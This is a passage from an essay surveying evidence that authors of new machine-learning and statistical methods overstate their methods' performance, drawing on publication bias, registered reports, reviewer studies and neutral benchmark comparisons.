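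| Period | Papers with a win rate | Mean number of baselines | Mean win rate | Expected if all methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2006 | 5 | 2.6 | 100% | 43% |
| 2013–2019 | 11 | 2.9 | 76% | 36% |
| 2020–2025 | 9 | 7.7 | 69% | 16% |

In recent papers, the new method wins about four times as often as it would if all the methods compared were equally good, while in earlier papers it wins about twice as often. The lowest win rate in the sample, 33% on 15 datasets, comes from a paper with 11 baselines, where equally good methods would each win about 8% of the time. The falling win rate is therefore weak evidence that authors have become more modest.

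Ebiele and colleagues also fitted a linear regression in which the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods explain a third of the variance in win rates (R² = 0.33). With only 25 papers, though, three variables unrelated to win rates would explain an eighth of the variance on average, and the study's definition of a win guarantees that the number of baselines has some effect.

Other choices probably raised the win rates. When a paper reported results for several configurations, Ebiele and colleagues recorded the one with the highest win rate, and they counted several new methods in one paper as a single competitor. They started from three studies they knew and kept only methods that other researchers regularly use as baselines, or extensions of those methods. Popular methods are likely to be better than average, so some of their wins may be deserved. Ebiele and colleagues estimate that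 their sample covers about half of all new filter methods, but that figure is too high because the estimate of the total stops at 2020 and seven of their 28 papers are later.

Only six of the 28 papers compared their methods with the simplest alternative, a model that uses all the variables. In those six, the new methods beat it on 74% of datasets on average. Ebiele and colleagues conclude that most new methods cannot outperform the full set of variables, but six papers are too few to support that. The new method did worse against the full set than against the other baselines in only three of the six. The other 22 papers don't show whether selecting variables improved predictions.

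### Counting by machine

Most of these surveys were done by hand and cover fewer than 60 papers, but an automated search can cover thousands. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 for "state of the art" and its variants. Oh's figures add up to 20,417 matches in 66,263 papers, or 31%. The share ranged from 20% at the language processing conference ACL in 2025 to 53% at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. The overall share fell from 33% to 29% over the period, while the number of matching abstracts doubled.

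These percentages don't measure how often new methods win. Many accepted papers propose no method, and Oh notes that the search misses equivalent phrases such as "achieves the best performance". The search also counts abstracts that say state-of-the-art models fail at some task. The decline at CVPR, from 53% to 41%, could reflect more modest authors, different topics or a change in fashionable wording.

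To test how much a first place on average means, Oh also compared the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards in pairs. A lead passed if it was more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across datasets, if the leader won on more than 60% of datasets, and if reversing the order required removing more than 20% of datasets. In more than half of the pairs, the leader failed at least one test. More data did not necessarily help, since failures on MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, were about as common with all 57 subjects as with 7. The pairs come from leaderboards and not from claims in papers, and models ranked close together are bound to fail often. Still, a better average is a weak standard for a win.

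Some databases are unsuitable for counting wins because they store only the best results from each paper. Timmer and colleagues found 3,568 results in 43 papers for which an earlier database held only 295. Baselines accounted for 1,919 of the 3,568, and the authors' own methods and their variations for the other 1,649. Calculating a win rate requires the baseline results, and counting how many variations the authors tried requires the results for those too.

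Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, used language models to extract data from 2,289 studies of routing, in which a system decides which part of a network, which model or which software agent should handle an input. They checked a sample of 150 papers by hand and found that 96.8% of the extracted entries were correct. They rated 38% of the comparisons they assessed as at high risk of bias. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how much results varied between random seeds, and without that information readers cannot judge how much of a method's lead may be due to chance.

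Some papers contain no usable comparison, so reading them faster does not help. In cluster analysis, a program groups objects without labelled examples, so there is usually no known right answer to score against. According to *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018), researchers very often propose new clustering methods without a sound comparison with earlier ones.

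### Positive results in other fields

Papers in other fields also report success at high rates. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises a study by Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007. The share with positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Among 152 standard psychology papers, the share was 96%, close to the 93% of articles on machine learning for fluid equations that claimed to beat traditional methods.

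The comparison is rough because in most sciences a positive result means that the data supported the authors' hypothesis, which could be almost anything. In a method paper, the hypothesis is nearly always that the authors' new method works better, and they can keep changing the method until it does. The unit of counting also matters, since new methods could win on 78% of the datasets in a paper while every paper still claimed success overall.

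Psychology has a useful comparison group in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before the results exist. Only 44% of 71 such reports had positive results, 52 percentage points below the rate for standard papers. This gap may overstate the effect of selection, since researchers might prefer the format for riskier ideas, but it gives some indication of how many failures a high published rate can hide.

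### What a high win rate leaves open

Counts of claims are mostly useful for judging whether authors oversell new methods, and we can learn little from them about whether simple models suffer in particular. Boulesteix, in *Benchmarking studies on supervised classification methods*, lists the 19 facts that the 2013 survey recorded about each article, and none of them is how complex the new method or its competitors were. Inventors of filter methods for variable selection, which are fairly simple, also report high win rates.

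We should also expect a high win rate if authors are honest and sensible, because they often drop bad ideas before writing. Suppose a laboratory tries ten ideas, two of which are real improvements, and tests them all fairly against well-tuned baselines. If it writes up only those two, its published win rate is 100% and both claims are true.

Boulesteix and colleagues point out that hundreds of authors had been claiming for more than ten years to outperform existing methods for classifying gene expression data, and they infer that something was wrong with the comparisons. The claims could all be true if each method improved on the last, but then the gains would accumulate. If 100 successive methods each cut the error rate by 2%, the last would make 87% fewer errors than the method they started from. If all 100 instead beat the same old baseline by 2%, every claim could be true with no progress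 after the first method. Counting the claims can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to run the methods against each other.

Readers also can't detect weak baselines from a paper's own claims. The automatically written baselines of Ellington and colleagues closed a median of 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published deep learning model.

Even a perfect count estimates only Pr(S = 1 | P = 1), the share of published studies that succeeded. Detecting publication bias requires knowing how much success raises a study's chance of publication, which can't be calculated without the number of studies that failed and were never published. The 43 method papers could have come from 50 attempts or from 500.

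## What is known about unpublished attempts and about reviewers

Medical researchers can sometimes count the studies that were never published. By 2005, an international committee of journal editors required researchers to register a clinical trial if they wanted to publish it (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*), so anyone can compare the register with the literature. Lists of funded projects can serve the same purpose. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

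Inventors of algorithms have no such register. Someone who tries an idea for three weeks and drops it leaves no public trace.

### A search for abandoned attempts

In 2015, statisticians in Munich ran a pilot study to look for unpublished attempts to find interacting variables with random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Two variables interact when, for example, a treatment helps patients with one genetic pattern more than other patients. Colleagues often mentioned in conversation the idea of using a finished forest to find such pairs, and many articles linked random forests with interactions, but only a moderate number showed that a forest could reliably recover the pairs. The statisticians suspected that many people had tried and given up.

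The statisticians emailed a questionnaire to 67 researchers, most of whom had published papers on random forests. It asked whether they had attempted this, how well it worked, whether and when they gave up, and whether they told anyone. Of the 28 replies, 24 answered at least one question. Because the replies were private, the statisticians did not publish a count of failures.

Such a count would have been very imprecise anyway. If 12 of the 24 had reported an abandoned attempt, the total among all 67 researchers could have been anywhere from 12 to 55 (18% to 82%), depending on the other 43. The statisticians suspected that people with an unpublished attempt were more likely to reply, but also that people still working on the problem might keep quiet to protect their idea. They also looked mainly among published authors, so they probably missed most people whose only attempt had failed.

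It was also hard to decide what to count, because neither "successful" nor "published" is a yes-or-no matter. A method may find interacting pairs when the variables have two possible values and miss them when the variables are continuous. A failed attempt may appear as a few lines in a large comparison, or as a software package with no article. Researchers often stop after a few disappointing runs, which leaves no finished study to classify, and an attempt that looks abandoned may be waiting for a journal's decision. The literature search found one published failure, a 2012 paper reporting that a forest's usual measures of importance miss interactions in data with very many variables unless a single variable also has a strong effect by itself. The pilot study did not estimate the size of the bias, but it led to the formal definition of publication bias with five yes-or-no variables.

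### Accepting papers before the results exist

Without a count of failures, the nearest thing to a controlled test is to remove the selection and see how the results change. Registered reports remove it because journals accept them based on the question, the hypotheses and the detailed plan. Once the study is finished, reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions. Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered the format and 483 completed papers.

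The drop from 96% to 44% positive results in psychology, mentioned earlier, comes from a comparison by Scheel and colleagues (2021), who looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper. Researchers were not randomly assigned to write registered reports or standard papers. They may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and the format may also attract researchers who already report carefully. The samples also differed. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that Scheel and colleagues found their standard papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the registered reports by journal or topic.

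O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports, in psychology, health and related fields, with two standard articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. On average, the data at least partly supported 78% of the hypotheses in a standard article and 46% of those in a registered report. The gap is 32 percentage points, down from 52, although part of the reduction may come from counting every hypothesis instead of only the first. Matching cannot correct for the fact that researchers choose which format to use.

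Lower quality seems unlikely to explain why registered reports have more null results. In an experiment that Chambers and Tzavella describe, 353 scientists rated published registered reports and standard papers, with some identifying details hidden. They rated registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Even with perfect matching, the gap would combine two effects, because registered reports stop reviewers from rejecting disappointing results and also give authors less reason to massage them. Results-blind review would separate the two. Authors finish the study first and reviewers then decide without seeing the results, which removes only the reviewers' preference. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* argues for withholding results from reviewers. By 2022 at least 13 journals, mostly in psychology and management, offered such a track.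 Comparing standard review, results-blind review and registered reports could show how much of the selection comes from reviewers and how much from authors.

The psychology figures do not apply to method papers because researchers can keep changing a method until it outperforms the alternatives. Failures could be more common than in psychology among first attempts at new algorithms, but less common among final versions.

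### Preregistration in machine learning

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses, design and planned analysis, with a timestamp, before starting the experiments. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes an ambiguity about whether anyone reviews the plan. This matters for publication bias because an unreviewed plan makes it harder for researchers to change the plan unnoticed but does not commit a journal to publishing the result.

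In 2020, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviewed protocols before results existed, and a successor followed in 2021. But Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, write that preregistration has not caught on, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need flexibility. The workshop organisers do not seem to have published how many accepted protocols ended with the new method losing, so there is no computational figure to compare with the 44%.

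Method development also fits the format badly. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, acknowledge that researchers can hardly predict the best hyperparameters, since finding them takes exploration. They suggest registering the tuning procedure instead of the settings, or exploring first and then clearly separating that work from the test. I think the second suggestion is more practical for a new algorithm, because the inventor can tinker for as long as necessary and register only the final comparison. This would prevent hand-picking of datasets and baselines at the end, but readers still wouldn't see the abandoned versions.

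Individual researchers sometimes preregister on their own. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result for a group of ideas from physics for shrinking small language models. Before each pilot experiment, the researchers posted a plain-text plan in a public repository, and a single measure chosen in advance decided the outcome. They also admit that their program for enforcing this procedure appears never to have run. This example shows that a preregistered negative result can become public, but not how often that happens.

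### What reviewers object to

ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, gives its reviewers a list of common objections that are not necessarily weaknesses. The organisers collected them over past conferences. Four of them are that the results do not surpass the state of the art, that the results are negative, that the method is too simple, and that the paper does not use the reviewer's preferred methodology, such as deep learning. A researcher who proposes a new linear model that ties with a neural network could meet all of these except the objection to negative results in one review. According to the guidelines, simpler solutions are preferable because they are less brittle and easier to deploy.

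This is the most direct sign that reviewers may disadvantage simple models in particular, not just methods that lose. The list does not show how often reviewers raise each objection, and the available counts are crude. At the ACL conference in 2023, authors could flag problems with their reviews, and they flagged 12.9% of all 12,606. The most common complaint, made about 5.4% of reviews, was that the reviewer relied on shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA" (state of the art). The organisers did not count these four objections separately, and authors are hardly neutral about reviews of their own papers.

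*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 684 reviews from 2022. A language model picked out passages that might show lazy thinking, meaning a reliance on shortcuts, and trained annotators labelled 500 of these passages. The most frequent kind was a request for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. The annotators agreed only moderately about the labels. Requests for more experiments can work against a new method, because each added baseline is another one to beat, so these findings are not simply evidence that reviewers push authors towards inflated claims.

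Reviewing is also very noisy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed a random 10% of the submissions to NeurIPS 2021. The committees disagreed about accepting 23% of the 882 papers analysed, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Some papers in which the new method loses should therefore be accepted if authors submit them, which helps to show whether such papers are filtered out before or during review.

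If authors submitted as many papers in which their new method lost as papers in which it won, and reviewers accepted 5% of the losing papers and 25% of the winning ones, one published method paper in six would report a loss. The chance of finding no losses among 43 papers, as Boulesteix and colleagues did, would then be about 0.04%. Their papers came from journals, where reviewing may work differently, but either reviewers accept far fewer than 5% of losing papers or authors hardly ever submit them. The second seems more likely to me, and it fits the finding about null results that nobody wrote up. Reviewers may still be the ultimate cause if authors hold papers back because they expect rejection.

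We know less about authors' habits. Bell and Kampman (2021) cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had started with it. Bell and Kampman write that someone could easily run the same survey in machine learning.

### Experiments on reviewers

The cleanest test of reviewer bias would give reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the new method wins. Psychologists have long had evidence that reviewers prefer some results over others. *Peer review and the publication process* cites Mahoney for the finding that reviewers tend to accept papers with confirmatory results and reject those that contradict established theories. The recent experiments on computer science reviewing described below varied other things.

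In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers cling to their initial scores by showing some participants a flawed version of a paper and correcting it after the first review. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a permissive or a restrictive policy on the use of language models. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the policy had almost no effect on scores. The ICML trial shows that experimenters can randomise at the scale of a real conference, but neither trial shows how reviewers treat a paper whose new method loses to a simpler one.

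Language models now matter as reviewers. Even under the restrictive policy at ICML, detection software classified only about half of the reviews it checked as written by humans. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an audit of language model reviewers that varied the author's name and institution. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that language models scored papers written by language models above matched papers by humans. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), papers that human reviewers gave an average of 2.5 or less still got at least a 3 from the models.

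The most relevant test is in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025). The researchers edited papers so that the reasoning no longer held up, and the automatic reviewers' scores did not change detectably. A reviewer who cannot judge whether a study is sound has little to rely on except how good the results look. Language models may therefore favour winning methods, but this is a guess until someone tests them on papers with the results varied. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* suggests that they may judge poorly because they learned from a literature in which nearly everything succeeds, but its author says this is untested.

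If human reviewers accepted 25% of papers whose new method wins and 12.5% of otherwise identical papers whose method loses, a trial with about 150 papers of each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That size is feasible, since NeurIPS has had several times as many papers reviewed twice. But the losing versions would have to contain invented results, and few authors would want a conference to judge their work on those. *The present and future of peer review* adds that participants who know they are in an experiment may behave differently.

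Journals could study publication bias without an experiment, because their own files contain the rejected manuscripts. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* followed drug trials submitted to eight medical journals in this way, but did not examine the reviewers' part separately. Some machine learning conferences publish their reviews, but in 2021 NeurIPS kept those of rejected papers private unless the papers' authors chose to release them. The survey in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that researchers in the field generally favour openness but worry about resubmission bias, in which a visible rejection counts against the paper at the next conference. Neither journal files nor published reviews would include work that was never submitted.

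### Whether to publish failures

Karl and colleagues want conferences to accept more negative results, and they admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive performance. Their main argument is that leaving failures unpublished leads to wasted computing. Monthly output in artificial intelligence passed 4,000 papers in 2023 and was doubling about every 23 months, so several groups are bound to try the same idea, and each will repeat the computation if it can't see the earlier failures. Karl and colleagues also think that rewarding only successes discourages risky ideas and favours groups with a lot of computing power.

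Papers showing that an existing method does worse than people expected are better regarded, and appear more often, than papers about a new method that fails to beat existing ones. Examples are the 1994 analysis of why recurrent neural networks struggle to learn from distant events, which led to a better design, and the discovery that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. A researcher whose new network loses to linear regression therefore probably writes nothing, while one who shows that a famous network loses to linear regression has a publishable paper. As a result, the published literature may underrepresent the failures of unknown sophisticated models and overrepresent those of famous ones.

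*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that leaving failures unpublished was reasonable as long as finding a record of someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it, but that a language model can search thousands of such records quickly. Failures might also be useful as training data, and the paper cites work in which data on failed chemical reactions improved a model's predictions. It proposes a test in which language models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures. Nobody had run this test when the paper appeared in April 2026.

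The main objection is that an attempt may have failed only because the researchers executed it badly, by tuning the method too little, testing it on the wrong problem or making a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that a win can equally come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets. That is true, but it doesn't make failures informative. One version that wins a fair comparison is enough to show that a method can work, but researchers would have to rule out every reasonable version to show that it doesn't. A report that an idea failed with particular settings on particular datasets is easier to defend, but less useful to anyone considering a different version.

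Readers' time is limited too. If nine attempts in ten fail, publishing them all would multiply the literature by ten. Karl and colleagues would instead select failures that are surprising and analysed in depth, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than none. But if editors choose the surprising failures, publication again depends on the result. The published failures may teach useful lessons, but they cannot show how often new methods lose. A register with one line per attempt would be better for measuring that than a hundred well-written reports of failure, even if its entries gave almost no explanation of why each idea failed.

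Researchers may not want to publish their negative results. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which competing researchers prefer to publish them only when competition is not too fierce, and parts of machine learning are very competitive.

Venues for publishing negative results exist but have had mixed success. The NeurIPS workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* was still collecting unexpected negative results in 2023, and a similar workshop covers language processing. An online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years, and another journal's special issue on unexpected results had no follow-up. One image recognition contest in 2022 encouraged participants to share surprising negative results. This makes sense because contest winners already have a publication and lose nothing by describing what failed.

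*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers should prefer a paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that did not over a paper that combines three ideas for the same gain without testing them separately. This change would need no new venue. ACL went further in 2023 and replaced its single overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement. The organisers wanted every sound paper to appear at least in Findings, a secondary publication, with the main conference reserved for the most exciting ones. The *ACL’23 Peer Review Form* lists negative results about a widely held belief as one source of excitement. A new method that merely fails to beat its baselines contradicts no such belief, so its best chance was Findings. Counting the Findings papers that report such failures would show whether authors used that route.

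## The same method judged by its authors and by others

Researchers can't count unpublished attempts, but they can compare published successes with the results of other people's tests of the same methods. If inventors report fairly, a new method should beat its rivals about as often in other people's papers as in the inventors' own.

### Following pairs of methods

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied software for the 450K microarray, a chip that measures methylation (a chemical marking of DNA) at about 450,000 places in the genome. Researchers have to clean the raw readings before using them, and statisticians have proposed dozens of ways to do it.

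Suppose somebody publishes method B with a table in which it beats an existing method, A. B's authors have an interest in that result. Later, another team introduces method C and compares it with both A and B. This team has no obvious stake in the order of A and B, so Buchka and colleagues treated its ranking of them as neutral. They also treated rankings in benchmark papers that introduced no method as neutral. They kept every pair of methods that appeared both in the newer method's own paper and in at least one later neutral paper.

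Newer methods should be better on average, so they should win more than half of even perfectly fair comparisons. If the introducing papers and the neutral papers covered different methods, some of the difference in win rates could come from the methods' ages. Comparing the same newer method with the same older one in both kinds of paper controls for this.

| What counts as one comparison | Pairs of methods | Newer method wins in its own paper | Newer method wins in neutral papers |
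|---|---|---|---|
| A whole paper | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| A substudy within a paper | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. A substudy is a separate comparison within a paper, usually of a different aspect of performance. The first row leaves out substudies that covered only some of a paper's methods.

The newer method's win rate falls by 30 percentage points when people without a stake make the comparison, which suggests considerable optimistic bias. But it stays above the 50% we would expect if newer methods were no better than older ones, so there also seems to have been real progress. The second row shows that inventors reported losing about one substudy in six, though they almost always came out ahead overall. Norel and colleagues found much the same when authors used several measures.

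Selective publication alone could explain why the newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons. If it wins 64.3% of fair comparisons, this result would be expected if losses were a tenth as likely to be published as wins. Adjusting the method or the choice of data could produce the same figure.

The evidence of progress is also somewhat uncertain. A pair enters the study only if a later team thought both methods worth testing. New methods that everyone ignored are left out, and they were probably worse than average, so the 64.3% may overstate how good new methods are as a group.

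The study has other limits, and Buchka and colleagues call it illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which kind of paper he was reading, expected inventors to be optimistic, and sometimes had to interpret blurred or ambiguous graphs, which could have widened the gap. They recorded only which method won, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. The comparisons also depend on each other, because one paper can supply several pairs and a popular pair counts many times in the neutral column but only once in the other. Buchka and colleagues therefore calculated no confidence intervals. The study also covers only one kind of software for one chip.

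### The size of the leads in another field

Studies of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, give some idea of how large the leads are. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* collected 1,395 comparisons that had a winner from 29 papers by inventors of SMOTE variants, and the variants beat plain SMOTE in 79.0% of them. The paper also reports new tests of SMOTE and nine of its simpler variants on 42 prediction tasks, using two strong models, random forests and boosted trees. For every variant, the median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002, both in AUC and in a similar measure that concentrates on the rare class. In the inventors' own papers, the median lead was 0.021 for the variant RSMOTE and 0.018 for FW-SMOTE.

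For five of the variants, the researchers found no usable public code, so they had AI systems write programs from the papers and checked each program against a published number. Two of the programs, including the one for RSMOTE, did not reproduce their paper's results. The FW-SMOTE program came close to its paper's results, but its lead appeared only when the researchers chose its settings by looking at the test data, which is the overfitting described earlier.

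A faulty program could explain the failure with RSMOTE, although the researchers reproduced that paper's scores for plain SMOTE and for no resampling. The two sets of results also don't measure quite the same thing. Inventors often use measures that depend on the model's cutoff between the two classes, which artificial examples shift. They also often test with weaker models, which benefit more from resampling. Some variants may therefore have an advantage that the rerun could not detect.

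An older independent benchmark by Kovács compared 85 methods on 104 datasets. For each of four types of model, the best method's average AUC was 0.003 to 0.009 higher than plain SMOTE's, a smaller gain than Kovács had expected. Even these figures probably overstate the gain, because the best of 85 scores is partly due to luck.

### Whether newer software is more accurate

Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice, is indicative* that a bioinformatics program's age did not predict its accuracy in neutral benchmarks, whether they used its year of publication or its age relative to the other programs in the same benchmark. If new methods usually improved on old ones, newer programs should have ranked higher. The study drew on 68 papers that met the criteria of Boulesteix and colleagues for a neutral comparison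 and together ranked 498 programs by accuracy and speed. Gardner and colleagues converted each rank to a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first and averaged the ranks of programs that appeared in several benchmarks. A program's speed, its citations, the standing of its journal and the reputation of its authors did not predict accuracy either. *A bioinformatician, computer scientist, and geneticist lead bioinformatic tool development* later found no significant link between accuracy and the developers' academic field.

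This does not fit well with the methylation study. If newer programs beat older ones in 64% of pairs throughout bioinformatics, the rank correlation between newness and accuracy would be about 0.4, which should be clear in a sample of 498 programs. Perhaps methods for the methylation chip improved faster than most. Neutral researchers may also leave out old programs that nobody uses any more, which would hide some progress because the old ones they still test would be unusually good.

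Another explanation is that old programs improve too. Gardner and colleagues dated a program by its first publication, but many developers kept working on theirs for years. Only signs of such work on GitHub, a website where developers share code and record changes, predicted accuracy. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of recorded changes and 0.21 with the number of contributors. These correlations are weak, each accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in ranks, and accurate programs could attract more contributors rather than result from having them. But they suggest that a new method's paper may compare it with an old version of a rival program that has since improved.

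The result is hard to reconcile with the claims in method papers. If nearly every new program beat the existing ones, as its authors reported, a program's age would predict its accuracy well.

Gardner and colleagues found far fewer programs of middling speed and accuracy than they would expect if speed and accuracy were unrelated. They suspect publication bias, since a program that is neither the fastest nor the most accurate may be hard to publish, but they could not verify this. They also found more slow, inaccurate programs than expected, although reviewers should have been even less willing to accept those. Such programs may have looked better in the papers that introduced them, or they may have been good when they were new.

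### Inventors tested on each other's ground

A neutral paper usually differs from the paper that introduced a method in its datasets, competitors and measures, and in who runs the software, so a drop in the method's win rate does not show what caused it. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to separate the effects of these differences. They picked two methods for the same task, reproduced the published results of each, and then ran each method on the test that the other's inventors had designed, a procedure they call cross-design validation. Boulesteix worked on both this experiment and the methylation study, so they are not entirely independent.

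They did this for two tasks. The first was sorting cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data, with the methods PINSPlus and NEMO. The second was finding genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, with the methods SFMEB and MBCdeg. Papers qualified only if their authors had published working code for the results, and most had not. The inventors of these four methods were therefore unusually open, and a typical method might do worse.

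SFMEB is the clearest example of a method that did better in its inventors' tests than in someone else's. Its inventors compared six methods on simulated data, where they knew which genes really differed, and used AUC to measure how well each method ranked those genes above the others. SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of their 15 settings. If all six methods had been equally good, each would have come first in two or three. In the 24 settings that MBCdeg's inventors designed, SFMEB did worse than all three competitors in 17, while by chance it would have come last in about six. It clearly beat them in five of the remaining seven, where a large share of the genes differed, mostly in the same direction.

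Differences between the two sets of simulations explain much of this. Most of SFMEB's home settings had only one sample per group. The standard versions of two popular competitors, edgeR and DESeq2, are not meant for single samples and stop with an error, so SFMEB's inventors substituted other versions. Some of the home settings also mixed two datasets with different properties, which makes it hard to put samples on a common scale, a step that most methods need but SFMEB does not. The away settings had three samples per group and no such mixtures. SFMEB's median AUC stayed near 0.65 in all of them, lower than its worst median at home (0.72). Its rank in the away settings depended mostly on its competitors' scores, which varied.

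The inventors of SFMEB had also made a mistake, but it hurt their own method. A default option in a software package had changed some AUC values to 1 minus the correct value, so that a poor 0.3 became a good 0.7. This affected only the competitors, so SFMEB's lead grew when Nießl and colleagues corrected it. Inventors may look harder for errors that hurt their own method, but they can still miss some.

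MBCdeg also did worse in other researchers' tests. Every competitor beat it in 10 of the 15 settings that SFMEB's inventors had designed. In its own inventors' tests, it had done well when fewer than half of the genes differed but had sometimes failed badly when more did, and they discussed those failures at length in their paper.

In the cancer task, the inventors of PINSPlus judged it by whether the patient groups it found differed significantly in survival. The groups did in 25 of the 34 datasets, more than for any of its three competitors. On NEMO's ten datasets, PINSPlus was among the three worst methods by that standard. On the PINSPlus datasets, NEMO found significant differences in only 16 of the 34 but still beat the three original competitors. Each method thus beat the other on its own inventors' data.

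Nießl and colleagues then changed one component of the test at a time, and the datasets had the largest effect in both tasks. This was surprising in the cancer task, because both teams took the same three kinds of measurement from the same public archive. All ten cancer types used to test NEMO were also among the 34 used to test PINSPlus, and PINSPlus had found significant differences in nine of those ten when its inventors tested it on their own version of the data. The datasets differed mainly in how the teams had prepared them. For one type of lung cancer, the PINSPlus team had 110 patients and about 23,000 methylation measurements per patient, while the NEMO team had 341 patients and kept only the 5,000 measurements that varied most.

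Here the choice and preparation of data mattered more than badly tuned baselines, a frequent focus of debates about simple and complicated models. In the gene task, replacing one paper's competitors and their settings with the other's hardly changed how SFMEB and MBCdeg ranked. The cancer papers had one competitor in common but ran it with different settings. Its results differed considerably between the two versions, but neither was consistently better.

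Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's test, but four methods are far too few to show how often this happens. NEMO might have been the exception because its inventors added it to a benchmark they had already published, which left them less room to fit the test to the method.

### Innocent reasons for the gap

Nießl and colleagues point to mechanisms that would make a method look worse in someone else's paper even if everybody behaved well. They can't rule out that the inventors tailored their tests, but they don't assume it.

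One is expertise, because outsiders may not know which settings suit a method on a new kind of data. Nießl and colleagues chose all settings before they saw any results, mostly by keeping the original values. They admit that the inventors of PINSPlus might have rescaled NEMO's data before running it. They also admit that their own inexperience may have hurt MBCdeg, although they tried a second value for its main setting and it did not help. Some neutral studies avoid the problem by asking the inventors to check the settings or to run their own methods as co-authors.

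Who should test a method depends on what readers want to know. Those who want to know what it can achieve need the score an expert gets with it. A hospital or laboratory that will use it without expert help may learn more from a test by competent outsiders, and a method that works only for its inventors has a weakness. Tests by outsiders probably favour simple models somewhat, since they have fewer settings to get wrong.

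A method's inventors may also not have said precisely which problems and data it is meant for. The NEMO team judged subtypes by their relation to clinical facts such as tumour stage, as well as by survival, and PINSPlus was only average on the clinical measures. This is a weakness only if PINSPlus was meant to find subtypes that differ clinically, and its inventors had tested it only on survival. Similarly, nobody had said whether MBCdeg was suitable for data with one sample per group, which its rivals' inventors used in most of their settings.

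A method can be especially useful for certain kinds of data within its field. NEMO can handle patients who are missing one type of measurement entirely, and in its own paper it beat its competitors by more on such data than on complete data. PINSPlus needs complete data, so Nießl and colleagues had to leave those tests out, which may have made NEMO look less useful than it is. SFMEB also showed a real strength in the settings used in its own paper, since a method for data that are hard to put on a common scale is useful.

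Inventors can use this defence to excuse almost any defeat afterwards. It is more convincing if they say in advance where their method should win and where it should not, because other teams can then test those predictions on new data. If the method wins where they predicted, the original lead was real but narrower than it seemed. If it loses there too, even with the inventors' help, its apparent advantage on that kind of data was probably an accident of the original data.

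These mechanisms make it harder to say how much of the 30-point drop in the methylation study came from biased reporting. They matter less to someone choosing a method, who probably lacks the inventors' skill and datasets and should expect worse results than the inventors reported, whatever the cause.

### Familiarity and preference in other fields

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that most claims in papers introducing a method are exploratory and need confirmation elsewhere, because inventors both prefer their own method and know it better. Researchers in other fields have also had difficulty separating the effects of preference and familiarity.

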